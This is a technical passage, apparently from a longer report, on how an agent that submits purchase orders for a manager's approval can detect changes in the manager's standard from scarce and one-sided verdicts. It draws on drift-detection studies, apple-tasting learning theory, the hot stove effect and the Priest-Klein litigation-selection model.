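When the manager becomes stricter, recall on rejections falls sharply because the model now fails to predict half of them. Recall doesn't change when the manager becomes more lenient, so DDM-OCI would miss that change, but Linear Four Rates could detect it from the drop in precision. Ranking quality stays perfect in both cases because the rejected orders are still bolder than the approved ones. A detector based on ranking can detect that the manager has started to care about something else, such as the supplier, but not that the boundary has only moved up or down the same scale.

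The table is also based on the assumption that the agent submits orders it expects the manager to reject. In practice, it would probably hold them back. Every rejection in the record would then be one the model failed to predict, so recall on rejections would be zero both before and after a change. Precision on rejections would be undefined, because the record would contain no predicted rejections. The agent could track only the share of submitted orders that the manager approves, which again amounts to counting rejections.

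### The 2017 comparison

Wang and colleagues presented their work as the first systematic study of drift in imbalanced streams. They generated artificial streams of 3,000 cases, each with one change after case 1,500. To study real drift, they put one case in ten in the rare class, a rate ten times that of the manager's rejections. They ran each detector with two versions of the same classifier, an ensemble of 15 small neural networks. One version learned from the data as they came, and the other used *oversampling*, which trains on rare cases more often to offset their scarcity.

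The test closest to a moved boundary used two input values and a limit on their sum, which jumped from 7 to 13. The results were as follows:

| Detector | Oversampling | Runs in which it detected the change | False alarms per run | Average delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM-OCI | No | 61% | 0.39 | 23 |
| DDM-OCI | Yes | 100% | 3.87 | 151 |
| Linear Four Rates | No | 10% | 0.02 | 865 |
| Linear Four Rates | Yes | 100% | 13.73 | 65 |
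| Prequential AUC | No | 0% | 1.00 | none detected |
| Prequential AUC | Yes | 0% | 1.00 | none detected |

The 100% detection rates are weak evidence that the detectors responded to the change. With oversampling, Linear Four Rates raised an alarm about every 200 cases. Random alarms at that rate would also have "detected" the change in more than 99% of runs, because they had 1,500 cases in which to do so. Its delay of 65 cases is better evidence, since random alarms would have taken about 200. When the limit moved gradually over 500 cases, the delay rose to 123 cases for Linear Four Rates and 342 for DDM-OCI, both with oversampling.

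Prequential AUC never detected the moved limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the change was too mild, but the ranking argument could also explain the result, because a model that had learned to rank cases by their sum would rank them equally well under either limit. Swapping the two classes entirely reverses the ranking, and without oversampling the same detector detected that change in every run, after an average of 884 cases.

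Without oversampling, the classifier often predicted only the common class. Its recall on the rare class was then zero, so a change could not show up as a drop in recall. In the test where the classes swapped places, DDM-OCI and Linear Four Rates never detected the swap without oversampling. With it, they detected the swap in 97% and 91% of runs, respectively.

Linear Four Rates reacted in almost the same way in another test, where the limit stayed at 7 and only the mix of common cases changed (virtual drift). This is more worrying for an agent trying to infer its manager's preferences. With oversampling, the detector signalled a change in every run after an average of 59 cases, with 13.48 false alarms.

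Even the moved-limit test changed the mix of inputs as well as the boundary, because the researchers kept the rare class at 10% of cases after moving the limit. This removed the change in rejection rate that counting rejections would detect, and added a change in inputs that a real change of preference need not produce.

False alarms also made the predictions worse. After each alarm, the system discarded its classifier and trained a new one, losing what it had learned from the few rare cases. Once the limit had moved, the oversampling classifier recognised 29% of rare cases with no detector, 11% with DDM-OCI and only 3% with Linear Four Rates. A purchasing agent that reset its model after a false alarm would throw away rejections that took months to collect.

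### More extreme imbalance

Korycki and Krawczyk tested six detectors on 24 streams, 12 of them from real applications. On the artificial streams, they varied the ratio between the largest and smallest classes from 50:1 to 500:1. They judged each detector by how well a classifier performed when it adapted to the changes the detector signalled, so their results don't include detection delays.

Three standard detectors failed throughout this range. DDM-OCI and PerfSim, which tracks all the counts of right and wrong predictions, performed reasonably well below about 200:1 and much worse above it. A manager who rejects 1% of orders produces a ratio of 99:1. If the manager becomes more lenient and rejects only 0.5%, the ratio rises to 199:1, about where these two detectors started to fail.

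The detectors also performed worse when a change affected only some of the classes. Their performance began to decline when fewer than 70% of classes changed and was lowest below 30%. Changes in the rare classes were hard to detect among the many cases that stayed the same.

Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a detector called RBM-IM to solve both problems. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct typical cases from each class, with extra weight on the rare ones, then monitors changes in how well the network reconstructs new cases. Because it tracks each class separately, it could detect a change in a single rare class, and it remained reliable at class-imbalance ratios above 400:1.

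RBM-IM did best on 20 of the 24 streams. The exceptions included the only two streams with two classes, which most resemble a record of approvals and rejections. On those, DDM-OCI beat RBM-IM by 74 to 72 and 83 to 79 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 100. The researchers suspect that RBM-IM had too little data to learn from on its weaker streams. The smaller two-class stream had 14,980 cases, which the purchasing agent would take almost two and a half years to accumulate. RBM-IM also works in batches of 25 to 100 cases, and a batch of 100 orders would contain one rejection on average.

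### Detectors that use no verdicts

Because rejections are scarce and proposals are plentiful, one option is to look for a change in the proposals instead. Researchers also do this to save money, since they often have to pay people for labels, meaning the correct answers. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that labeling 0.5% of the 500 million daily posts on Twitter by hand would cost $50,000 a day.

Their method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), watches the cases that the classifier finds hard. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, draw a dividing line between two classes with a zone of uncertainty on either side, called the *margin*. For classifiers without a margin, MD3 trains several models on different subsets of the input features and counts a case as uncertain when the models disagree enough. The *margin density* is the share of cases in the uncertain zone. MD3 updates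 it after each case by

$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the new case is uncertain and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly old cases lose their influence. If $M_t$ strays too far from its usual value in either direction, MD3 suspects a drift and requests a batch of labels. It retrains the classifier only if those labels show that accuracy has dropped.

On four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data, the two versions of MD3 came within about one percentage point, on average, of the accuracy of a detector that used every label, though they used labels for only 5% to 19% of cases. They also raised fewer false alarms than a method that checked for any change in the inputs, because they ignored changes far from the boundary between the two classes.

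Suppose the agent is unsure about orders that score between 2.1 and 2.5. About 1.2% of its orders fall in this margin. If the agent's average boldness falls to −0.25, the share drops to about 0.6%, a change MD3 could detect. If the manager instead moves the boundary to 2.054 and the agent keeps filing the same kinds of orders, the share stays at 1.2%, which doesn't trigger a request for labels from MD3.

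Even if the detector requested a batch of 500 verdicts, its accuracy check would be weak. If the error rate of a model that always predicts approval rises from 1% to 2%, the model makes ten errors in the batch on average instead of five. Requiring accuracy to drop by more than two standard deviations, as the researchers did in their experiments, would confirm the change only a little over half the time.

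### Why proposals alone cannot reveal a moved boundary

No cleverer statistic can get around MD3's blindness to a moved boundary. Suppose that the agent draws its orders $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from a distribution $P$ that stays the same when the manager changes. A detector without access to new verdicts must decide from the orders alone, perhaps with the help of a classifier trained on old verdicts. Let $a(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be 1 if the detector has raised an alarm by order $t$, and 0 if it hasn't. The probability of an alarm by then is

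$$\int a(x_1,\dots,x_t)\,P(x_1)\cdots P(x_t)\,dx_1\cdots dx_t.$$

This expression does not include the manager's current boundary, so the probability does not depend on where the boundary lies. The detector will therefore raise alarms exactly as often after the boundary changes as it would have without a change.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) also state, in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, that without labels a detector can find virtual drift, or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but not real drift alone. The successes of MD3 don't contradict this. When Sethi and Kantardzic added drift to ordinary data sets, they shuffled the values of some input features for one class, which changes the inputs as well as their relation to the labels.

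MD3 can miss drift even when the inputs change. In one synthetic test, the classifier's error rate rose by 50 percentage points while the margin density moved by only 5, because the cases had shifted outside the margin. The researchers consider such drastic changes rare in practice. It is much more common for a manager to change their mind while the orders stay the same.

An agent might respond to rejections by proposing different orders, and a detector that monitors only the orders could then pick up the change indirectly. But the agent has to see the verdicts before it can respond, so a detector that monitors the verdicts would be quicker.

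### Choosing which cases to ask about

If verdicts are necessary but the manager has little time, the agent can ask about a few selected orders. A common strategy is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the agent asks about the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. This is efficient for learning a fixed boundary because the answers to easy cases are predictable.

It can also detect a moved boundary when only boldness matters. If the agent keeps asking about orders that score between 2.1 and 2.5 and the boundary drops to 1, the manager will reject all of them. These rejections will show that the boundary has moved, but not how far.

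Real orders differ in more than one way, however. The manager may start objecting to a particular supplier, including its cheap, routine orders that score around 0.5. The model predicts approval for these orders with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling never selects them. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore mix random queries with those chosen for uncertainty, so that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

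Random queries are a slow way to find a small change. If the new objection affects 1% of orders, 20 random questions have an 18% chance of including at least one affected order. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 questions. If the manager is sometimes inconsistent, a single rejection may not be convincing, so the agent should ask about similar orders before drawing a conclusion.

### Searching for a local change with few labels

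*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes PASS, a method for detecting changes confined to a small region of the possible inputs, such as the manager's changed band. PASS combines a broad search with follow-up questions. It is for models that predict numbers, such as prices.

PASS splits each batch of labels between follow-up and exploration. For follow-up, it picks earlier cases at random, favouring those where the model made large errors, and requests labels for nearby inputs. For exploration, it divides the input space into cells and favours those it has not visited for a long time, so it never permanently abandons a cell. A chart then tracks either the largest errors in each batch or how widely the errors vary.

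In simulations with inputs of two to eight dimensions, Pyeon and colleagues gave PASS 20 labels per batch and set false alarms to come 200 batches apart. To create a change, they added a constant to the true values inside a region covering 1% to 3% of the input space. The table gives the range of average detection delays over four test functions when the region covered 1%, the change was sudden and PASS spent a fifth of its labels on exploration. The paper describes the delays as numbers of observations, but the chart updates only once per batch, so they must be numbers of batches.

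| Size of the change, relative to random noise | Delay in batches | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 105–120 | 2,100–2,400 |
| Twice the noise | 39–43 | 770–870 |
| Three times the noise | 16–19 | 310–380 |

For the smallest change, the delay was over 100 batches, only modestly shorter than the 200 batches between false alarms. Larger changes were much easier to detect. In tests of sudden changes in a 1% region, PASS with its labels split equally between the two uses had delays 39% shorter on average than random sampling. Random sampling labels a point in such a region only once every five batches, whereas PASS can return to the region as soon as it finds a large error there.

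Using 80% of the labels for exploration was usually the worst of the three settings tested, and Pyeon and colleagues recommend 20% to 50%. The lower end suits small or weak changes, where repeated measurements in a suspicious area help most. Slow changes took longer to detect. When a change of three times the noise built up over 30 batches, the delays roughly doubled to 33–36 batches, again with a 1% region and 20% of the labels used for exploration.

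They also tested PASS on British electricity prices, fitting a model to 2020 data and then monitoring prices through the 2022 energy crisis. PASS could use only 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day. It signalled a change around 9 March, and its results closely matched those from monitoring all 48. Randomly sampling 8 prices a day missed that change and detected only a later one in August. The labels PASS chose also showed that the model was failing mainly between 16:00 and 17:00.

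Pyeon and colleagues expect the approach to extend to classification, but they tested it only on numerical predictions. A large error in a predicted price shows both that something changed and by how much, while an unexpected rejection doesn't show the size of the change. PASS could also request a label for almost any input, whereas the purchasing agent gets verdicts only on orders it submits. Submitting an order just to learn the verdict would deliberately test the manager's boundary, which has its own drawbacks. The agent could still use the follow-up step with little extra effort. After an unexpected rejection, it could ask the manager about two or three similar orders it already planned to file, instead of waiting for hundreds of unrelated verdicts.

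## Why is a loosened boundary harder to see than a tightened one?

When a manager loosens the boundary, the agent sees no unexpected rejection to follow up. The Bernoulli CUSUM took about twice as long to detect a halving of the rejection rate as a doubling, even assuming that the agent kept filing orders on both sides of the boundary. An agent that has learned the boundary will usually withhold orders it expects the manager to reject, so it may never discover a loosening.

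### When verdicts contain no evidence

Let $r_0(x)$ be the probability that the manager rejects an order with boldness score $x$ before a change, and $r_1(x)$ the probability afterwards. The two differ only inside the changed band. If the scores of the orders that the agent files have the density $q(x)$, each verdict supplies on average

$$D = \int q(x)\left[r_1(x)\ln\frac{r_1(x)}{r_0(x)} + (1-r_1(x))\ln\frac{1-r_1(x)}{1-r_0(x)}\right]dx$$

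nats of evidence for the change. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old verdicts on a single order, and it is zero wherever $r_0$ and $r_1$ are equal. Only orders in the changed band contribute to $D$. If the agent files none there, $D$ is zero, and Lorden's lower limit on the delay, $\ln\gamma/D$, becomes infinite.

Choosing each order in response to earlier verdicts doesn't help if the agent's choices stay outside the band. The manager is equally likely to reject the first order under either boundary, so the agent chooses its second order in the same way under both, and the chance of rejection is again the same. This holds for every later order too. The whole record therefore has the same distribution with or without the change, and no detector can reveal the change from it.

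The same argument applies to tightening and loosening, but an agent that avoids rejections files orders on only one side of the old boundary. When the boundary tightens, the manager starts rejecting some filed orders that the agent expected to pass. A loosening changes the verdict only for orders that the agent withholds, so the agent doesn't see the change. The table shows how many filed orders get a different verdict when the old boundary is 2.326, depending on the highest score the agent will file.

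| Highest score filed | Tightening to 2.054 | Loosening to 2.576 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 2.326 | 1 in 99 | none |
| 2.2 | 1 in 160 | none |
| 2.0 | none | none |

After the boundary tightens, an agent that files everything up to the old boundary gets its first contradictory rejection after 99 orders on average, which is less than a week's work. Because it expected no rejections, even one is strong evidence. The agent will usually become more cautious in response, so the rejections may soon stop. If the boundary loosens instead, the size of the change makes no difference. Even if the manager decided to approve every order, an agent with any of these limits would see nothing new.

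The last row shows an exception, a tightening that is as invisible as a loosening. The boundary tightens to 2.054, but the agent stops at 2.0 and never reaches it. The change does no harm while the agent keeps that limit. If the agent later raises its limit, it may get rejections and wrongly conclude that the manager has only just become stricter.

Real managers are inconsistent near their limits, so the changed band has no sharp edges. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) models such cases with a logistic curve, where the probability of a verdict rises smoothly. Suppose the manager rejects 27% of orders that score 0.1 below the boundary and 73% of those that score 0.1 above it. Under the old boundary, an agent that stops at 2.0 gets one rejection in about 3,900 orders. The tightening raises this rate to one in about 310, which the agent would notice within weeks, while the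 loosening lowers it to one in about 47,000. To rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, the agent would need about 11,700 approvals in a row, or nearly two years of work.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study one-sided feedback as the *apple tasting* problem, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in the 1990s. A learner sees apples one at a time and tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For the purchasing agent, filing an order corresponds to tasting, and an order the manager would approve is a good apple. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. Users seldom check the messages it hides, so it usually gets no feedback when it hides a legitimate one.

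A learner in this position sometimes has to act against its own prediction, and Helmbold and his colleagues worked out how often. Their method starts with any learner that, when it sees every correct answer, wrongly discards at most $M_-$ good apples and wrongly tastes at most $M_+$ rotten ones. The method tastes an apple whenever this learner advises it to, and when the learner advises discarding, it still tastes the apple with probability $\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where $T$ is the total number of apples.

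This probability balances two costs. Before correcting each of its $M_-$ errors, the learner discards about $\sqrt{T/M_-}$ good apples on average, which adds up to $\sqrt{TM_-}$. The extra tastings also number at most $T\sqrt{M_-/T} = \sqrt{TM_-}$ on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}.$$

If the purchasing agent plans for 10,000 orders and $M_-$ is 1, it should file 1% of the orders it expects the manager to reject. Only one drafted order in 200 scores between 2.326 and 2.576, so the agent would file one of these about once in 20,000 drafts, which is twice its planning horizon. By then it would have withheld about 100 orders that the manager would have approved. An agent that expects a stable relationship to last longer would notice a loosening even more slowly, because it would file a smaller share of the orders it expects to fail. If it plans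 for a million orders, it would file only one in 1,000 of them.

The agent doesn't have to choose these exceptions at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a deterministic method can learn from one-sided feedback any set of rules that is learnable in the simplest setting with full feedback. Raman and colleagues had already found such a method for some simple cases. Their learner counts the apples it discards and tastes one when the count reaches $\sqrt{T}$. A purchasing agent could count the orders it withholds from one supplier and file the hundredth.

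The number of unavoidable mistakes depends on which rules the manager might be using. Raman and colleagues proved that the lowest worst-case number either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or grows like $T$. The middle rate doesn't occur when a learner sees every correct answer and one of the rules fits them all. In one of their examples, the manager approves every supplier on an endless list except one, and an agent that files everything makes only one mistake. In another, the manager rejects every supplier except one, and the agent can't avoid on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes, because it has to try many bad suppliers or risk overlooking the good one. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough in both cases.

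A boundary on a continuous scale belongs to the worst class, in which mistakes grow in proportion to $T$, because an adversary who chooses the orders can always pick one from the range where the agent is still unsure. The adversary could do this even if the agent got full feedback, so the growth is due more to the adversary than to the missing verdicts.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, November 2026) lets the learner, rather than the adversary, choose the order in which to judge the $n$ items, having seen them all in advance. The unavoidable number of mistakes then follows one of four patterns: it stays constant, grows no faster than $\log n$, grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$ or grows like $n$. A boundary becomes easy to learn because the agent can file its orders from the mildest to the boldest and stop at the first rejection, so it makes at most one mistake.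 A purchasing agent can't see a year's orders in advance, but it can often choose which of several pending orders to file first.

Most of these results assume that the manager never changes. When verdicts are noisy, Raman and colleagues compare the learner with the best single fixed rule. Grant and Leslie state that their logistic curve's parameter is constant over time. Devale and colleagues let an adversary choose verdicts as the game goes on, but one fixed rule has to explain all of them. Methods that work very well under this assumption can fail badly without it. For example, an agent that stops for good at the first rejection will never notice if the manager later becomes more permissive.

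### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can make a proposer too cautious even when the principal never changes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. People and organisations repeat what worked and avoid what didn't, so they rarely correct a first impression that was too negative.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the purchasing agent tries 1,000 new suppliers and the manager would approve 70% of the orders from each. The agent drops a supplier if the manager rejects its first order, and otherwise files two more. These are the expected results:

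| Verdicts | Suppliers | Agent's estimate of the approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| First order rejected, supplier dropped | 300 | 0% |
| One of three approved | 63 | 33% |
| Two of three approved | 294 | 67% |
| All three approved | 343 | 100% |

The average estimate is 56%, though the true rate is 70% for every supplier. After the first order, the agent's estimate was 100% for 700 suppliers and zero for the other 300. Further orders lower the average for the 700 to 80%, but the 300 stay at zero because the agent never tries them again. If it had filed three orders with every supplier, the average estimate would have been correct.

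*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the learner never stops sampling completely. In one example, a learner draws two numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all its draws has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average because the ten new draws outweigh it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more draw.

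Accounting for sample size doesn't entirely remove the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average across all the alternatives they might meet. But when everything is normally distributed and good impressions lead to larger samples, most learners still end up with an estimate below the overall mean, while a minority have estimates high enough to keep the average correct.

A change in the manager's preferences introduces the same kinds of error into estimates that were correct. After a loosening, the agent's estimates for bold orders are too low, and it doesn't file the orders that would correct them. After a tightening, its estimates are too high, and it soon discovers the error through its normal work. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly or remembering less reliably makes people more willing to try risky and new things. An agent that gradually forgot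 old rejections would discover a loosening sooner, but it would also keep proposing orders that the manager still dislikes.

### A rational seller who stops learning

A learner can also get stuck even when it uses all its evidence correctly. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and doesn't know which of two demand models is true. In one example, a price $p$ leads to a sale with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under the first model and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the second. The best price is 0.78 if the first model is true and 1.33 if the second is. After each customer, the seller updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then offers the next customer the price with the highest expected profit on that offer.

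At a price of 1.00, both models put the probability of a sale at one half, so the seller can't learn from the customer's response which model is right. This is also the most profitable price for a seller who gives the second model a probability of 0.67. That seller charges 1.00, keeps the same belief and charges 1.00 again. Harrison and colleagues call this an *indeterminate equilibrium*.

Sellers who start with other beliefs can drift towards it. If the seller begins by giving the second model a probability $q_0$ below $\hat q = 0.67$, and the first model is true, the chance of ending up there is

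$$\frac{q_0(1-\hat q)}{\hat q(1-q_0)}.$$

Starting from even odds, a seller has a 50% chance of ending up at a price of 1.00. If the second model is true, the seller is certain to end up there. At that price, the seller loses 6% to 8% of the achievable revenue per customer, so the total loss keeps growing. In simulations, ruling out prices within 0.2 of 1.00 limited the total loss to about seven customers' worth of revenue.

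Some sellers avoid this problem. In another example with curved demand, the best price jumps past the uninformative one as the seller's belief changes, so learning continues. But in experiments with various demand models, Harrison and colleagues found that getting stuck was typical.

The purchasing agent stops learning more easily than the seller, who stops at only one particular belief. Suppose the agent suspects that the manager has loosened the boundary. An approved bold order gains one unit, and a rejected one loses four. If the agent considers only the next order, it will file one from the changed band only when it is more than 80% sure of the loosening. At 79% it withholds the order, receives no new evidence and stays at 79%. The same happens at every belief up to 80%.

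### Avoidance after the danger has gone

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) observed something similar in dogs, which they trained to jump over a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that preceded electric shocks. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, the dogs kept jumping long after the researchers had permanently switched off the shock. A dog that jumps every time can't find out that staying is now safe.

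Missing evidence may be only part of the reason. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* discusses WKY rats, a strain that learns to avoid shocks almost perfectly and so can't notice when they stop. These rats avoided less by the end of a session without shocks, but began the next session by avoiding again, even though the earlier session should have weakened the habit.

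Other experiments suggest that past avoidance needn't prevent learning once evidence is available. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid a shock lost their fear of the warning signal about as well as rats without that history. However, the experiments measured fear, and an animal can lose its fear and still keep avoiding.

### The cost of missing each change

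A missed loosening costs the company the value of orders that the agent could have placed. If the agent drafts 120 orders a week and the boundary rises to 2.576, the agent needlessly withholds about 31 orders a year. The manager never sees these orders and is therefore unlikely to correct the mistake. Each loss may be small, but the losses can continue because nothing in the record reveals the mistake.

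A missed tightening can lead to purchases that the manager doesn't want. If the manager catches every one, the manager only wastes some reviewing time. If the catch rate is $c$, an average of $(1-c)/c$ unwanted purchases go through before the first rejection. That average is one purchase at a catch rate of 50% and 19 at 5%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands late in a session.

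If the manager has given standing permission for some kinds of orders, the agent places them without review, so there may be no rejection. A manager who has become stricter may forget to withdraw the permission. The tightening can then stay hidden for as long as a loosening would, while the unwanted purchases continue.

Which mistake does more harm depends on the stakes. If the catch rate is 50% and the agent becomes more cautious after its first rejection, a tightening leads to about one unwanted purchase. That purchase would have to do 31 times as much harm as a withheld order to match the harm of missing the loosening for a year. This is unlikely for a box of printer paper that the company can return, but quite possible for a contract it can't cancel.

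## What happens to the signal when proposers adjust to the reviewer?

A manager who becomes stricter rejects some orders that would previously have passed. A sensible agent responds by filing milder orders, which is what the manager wants, and the rejection rate falls back towards its old level. The average delay of 670 orders for detecting a doubling applies to an agent that keeps filing the same kinds of orders. If the agent adjusts sooner, the extra rejections may stop before anyone counting them has enough evidence to detect the change.

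### A burst of rejections that fades

Suppose the boundary tightens from 2.326 to 2.054, which doubles the rejection rate to 2%. For simplicity, assume the manager rejects exactly every fiftieth order. The agent changes nothing until the fourth rejection, then lowers the average boldness of its orders from 0 to −0.272. This puts the new boundary 2.326 standard deviations above the average order, as the old one was, so the manager again rejects one order in a hundred. The table shows the value of a CUSUM that tests for a doubling of the rejection rate and raises an alarm at 3.58.

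| Orders since the change | Event | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | First rejection | 0.69 |
| 100 | Second rejection | 0.89 |
| 150 | Third rejection | 1.08 |
| 200 | Fourth rejection; the agent becomes more cautious | 1.28 |
| 300 | Fifth rejection | 0.97 |
| 396 | 96 approvals in a row | 0 |

The sum peaks at about 36% of the alarm height. A less regular pattern of rejections couldn't have set off the alarm before the agent adjusted either, because five rejections in a row add only 3.47. A sum that starts at zero therefore needs at least six rejections to reach the alarm height, and this agent retreats after four.

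From order 201 onwards, the verdicts have the same distribution as before the change, so no test of those verdicts can detect the change. All the evidence is in the first 200 orders, which contain four rejections instead of the expected two. A manager whose preferences had not changed would reject four or more of 200 orders about 14% of the time.

Many agents would adjust more gradually. Suppose the agent lowers its average boldness by 0.099 after each rejection and raises it by 0.001 after each approval. These steps cancel out when the manager rejects 1% of orders. Over $n$ orders with $R$ rejections, the agent's average boldness changes by

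$$-0.099R + 0.001(n-R) = -0.1\,(R - 0.01n).$$

The expression in brackets is the number of rejections beyond what the old rate would have produced. The average has to fall by 0.272 to bring the rate back to 1%, so the tightening produces about 2.7 extra rejections in total, however long the record becomes. An agent that didn't adjust would get one extra rejection per hundred orders indefinitely. The table shows rejections per week, ignoring chance variation, for an agent that files 120 orders a week. At the old rate, it would get 1.2 rejections a week.

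| Week after the tightening | Agent that does not adjust | Agent that adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The adjusting agent gets about seven rejections over the four weeks. An unchanged manager would give it 4.8 on average, and seven or more about 21% of the time. If the agent took steps twice as large, the tightening would produce only 1.4 extra rejections, so faster adjustment leaves less evidence of the change.

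An agent can also overreact to the tightening, and the hot stove effect may then keep it too cautious. If its average boldness drops to −0.5 and stays there, the stricter manager rejects about 0.5% of its orders, and the long-run rejection rate makes the tightening look like a loosening.

### Why win rates may not follow the law

Legal scholars have argued for forty years about a similar problem, which is whether the rate at which plaintiffs win shows that judges have become harder on them. That rate also depends on which disputes people take to court instead of settling, and they make that choice with the judges' current standard in mind.

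George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the argument in a 1984 article. In 2025, Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, restated the model and reviewed the evidence for it. Each dispute has a position $y$ on a line, which measures how badly the defendant behaved, and the plaintiff wins at trial if $y$ is at or above the legal standard $y^*$. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates $y$ with some random error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning from that estimate. If the plaintiff puts the chance at $P_p$ and the defendant puts it at $P_d$, they go to trial only when

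$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J},$$

where $C$ is the two sides' total cost of a trial, $S$ is their total cost of settling and $J$ is the damages at stake. Otherwise there is a settlement that both would prefer to a trial, and the model assumes that they reach it.

Priest and Klein set the right-hand side at one third. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap just wide enough for a trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the two sides would disagree just as much about the facts, but they would put the plaintiff's chance at about 2% and 0.1%, so they would settle.

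Trials tend to involve close cases, about half just above the standard and half just below. If judges raise the standard, the parties settle the cases that have become hopeless for the plaintiff, and a different set of close cases goes to trial. As the two sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% wherever the standard lies, if both sides have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates cannot be used to infer the legal standard or detect changes in it.

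The purchasing agent's rejection rate returns to 1% for much the same reason. The 1% depends on how many rejections the agent will tolerate, and the 50% in court depends on the balance of errors and stakes between the two sides, but neither depends on where the boundary is.

### How much does selection hide?

*Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues that win rates can still show a change in the law because selection is only partial. Litigants make mistakes, so some cases that aren't close also reach trial, and a new standard changes the outcome of some of them. The win rate therefore changes, but by less than it would without selection.

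A simplified version of the model gives a sense of how much smaller. Let the merits of all disputes follow a standard normal distribution, and let the chance of a trial fall off around the legal standard $y^*$ along a bell curve of width $\tau$. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial is then

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{y^*\,\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The table shows the effect of raising the standard from 0.5 to 1.

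| Disputes that go to trial | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 31% | 16% |
| Weak selection (τ = 1) | 36% | 24% |
| Moderate selection (τ = 0.5) | 41% | 33% |
| Strong selection (τ = 0.1) | 48% | 46% |

If every dispute went to trial, a researcher would need about 120 trials on each side of the change for an 80% chance of detecting it. With strong selection in which disputes go to trial, the same test would need about 10,000 trials on each side.

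Klerman and Lee's 2025 review puts the American settlement rate at about two thirds. In other countries it is often 20% or lower. Priest and Klein thought selection was very strong because about 1% of American cases reached trial and they inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee also reject the one-third figure for costs, which came from the share of damages that American lawyers commonly take as their fee. A plaintiff pays that share whether or not the case settles, so it is a poor measure of the added cost of a trial.

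Gelbach, in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013, revised 2016), called Klerman and Lee's conclusion unduly optimistic because a change in the law also changes which cases settle, and this can push the win rate in the wrong direction. In one of his examples, defendants know their own chance of losing and plaintiffs don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of defendants would lose 20% of the time, a third 50% and a third 80%, and that a trial costs each side 12% of the damages. Plaintiffs do best with a high demand that only defendants with an 80% chance of losing accept. The rest go to trial, where plaintiffs win 35% of cases.

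The law then shifts in the plaintiffs' favour, and three quarters of the 20% defendants become 50% defendants. There are now so many 50% defendants that plaintiffs gain by lowering their demand and settling with them as well. Only the remaining 20% defendants go to trial. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial falls from 35% to 20%, although their average chance of winning across all disputes has risen from 50% to 57.5%.

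Klerman and Lee rule out such cases by assumption in their proofs. In the Priest-Klein model, they assume that the distribution of case quality is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The normal distribution has this property. Gelbach objects that nobody can check the assumption, because case quality is an abstraction, and that Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom lacks the property even though it looks almost exactly like the normal. The second objection is weak, because that t distribution violates log-concavity only beyond about seven units from its centre, where there would be practically no cases. His settlement example is more worrying, since it requires only that plaintiffs change their demands when the odds change.

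Klerman and Lee's review supported their own earlier article, but they knew of only one study that tested the question directly. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession bring weaker discrimination claims, because they have more trouble finding new work. They found that plaintiffs won less often in recessions than at other times, whereas complete selection would have kept the win rate the same. The review also cites studies in which results varied with the judge's race, gender or appointing president, and complete selection would have hidden that variation.

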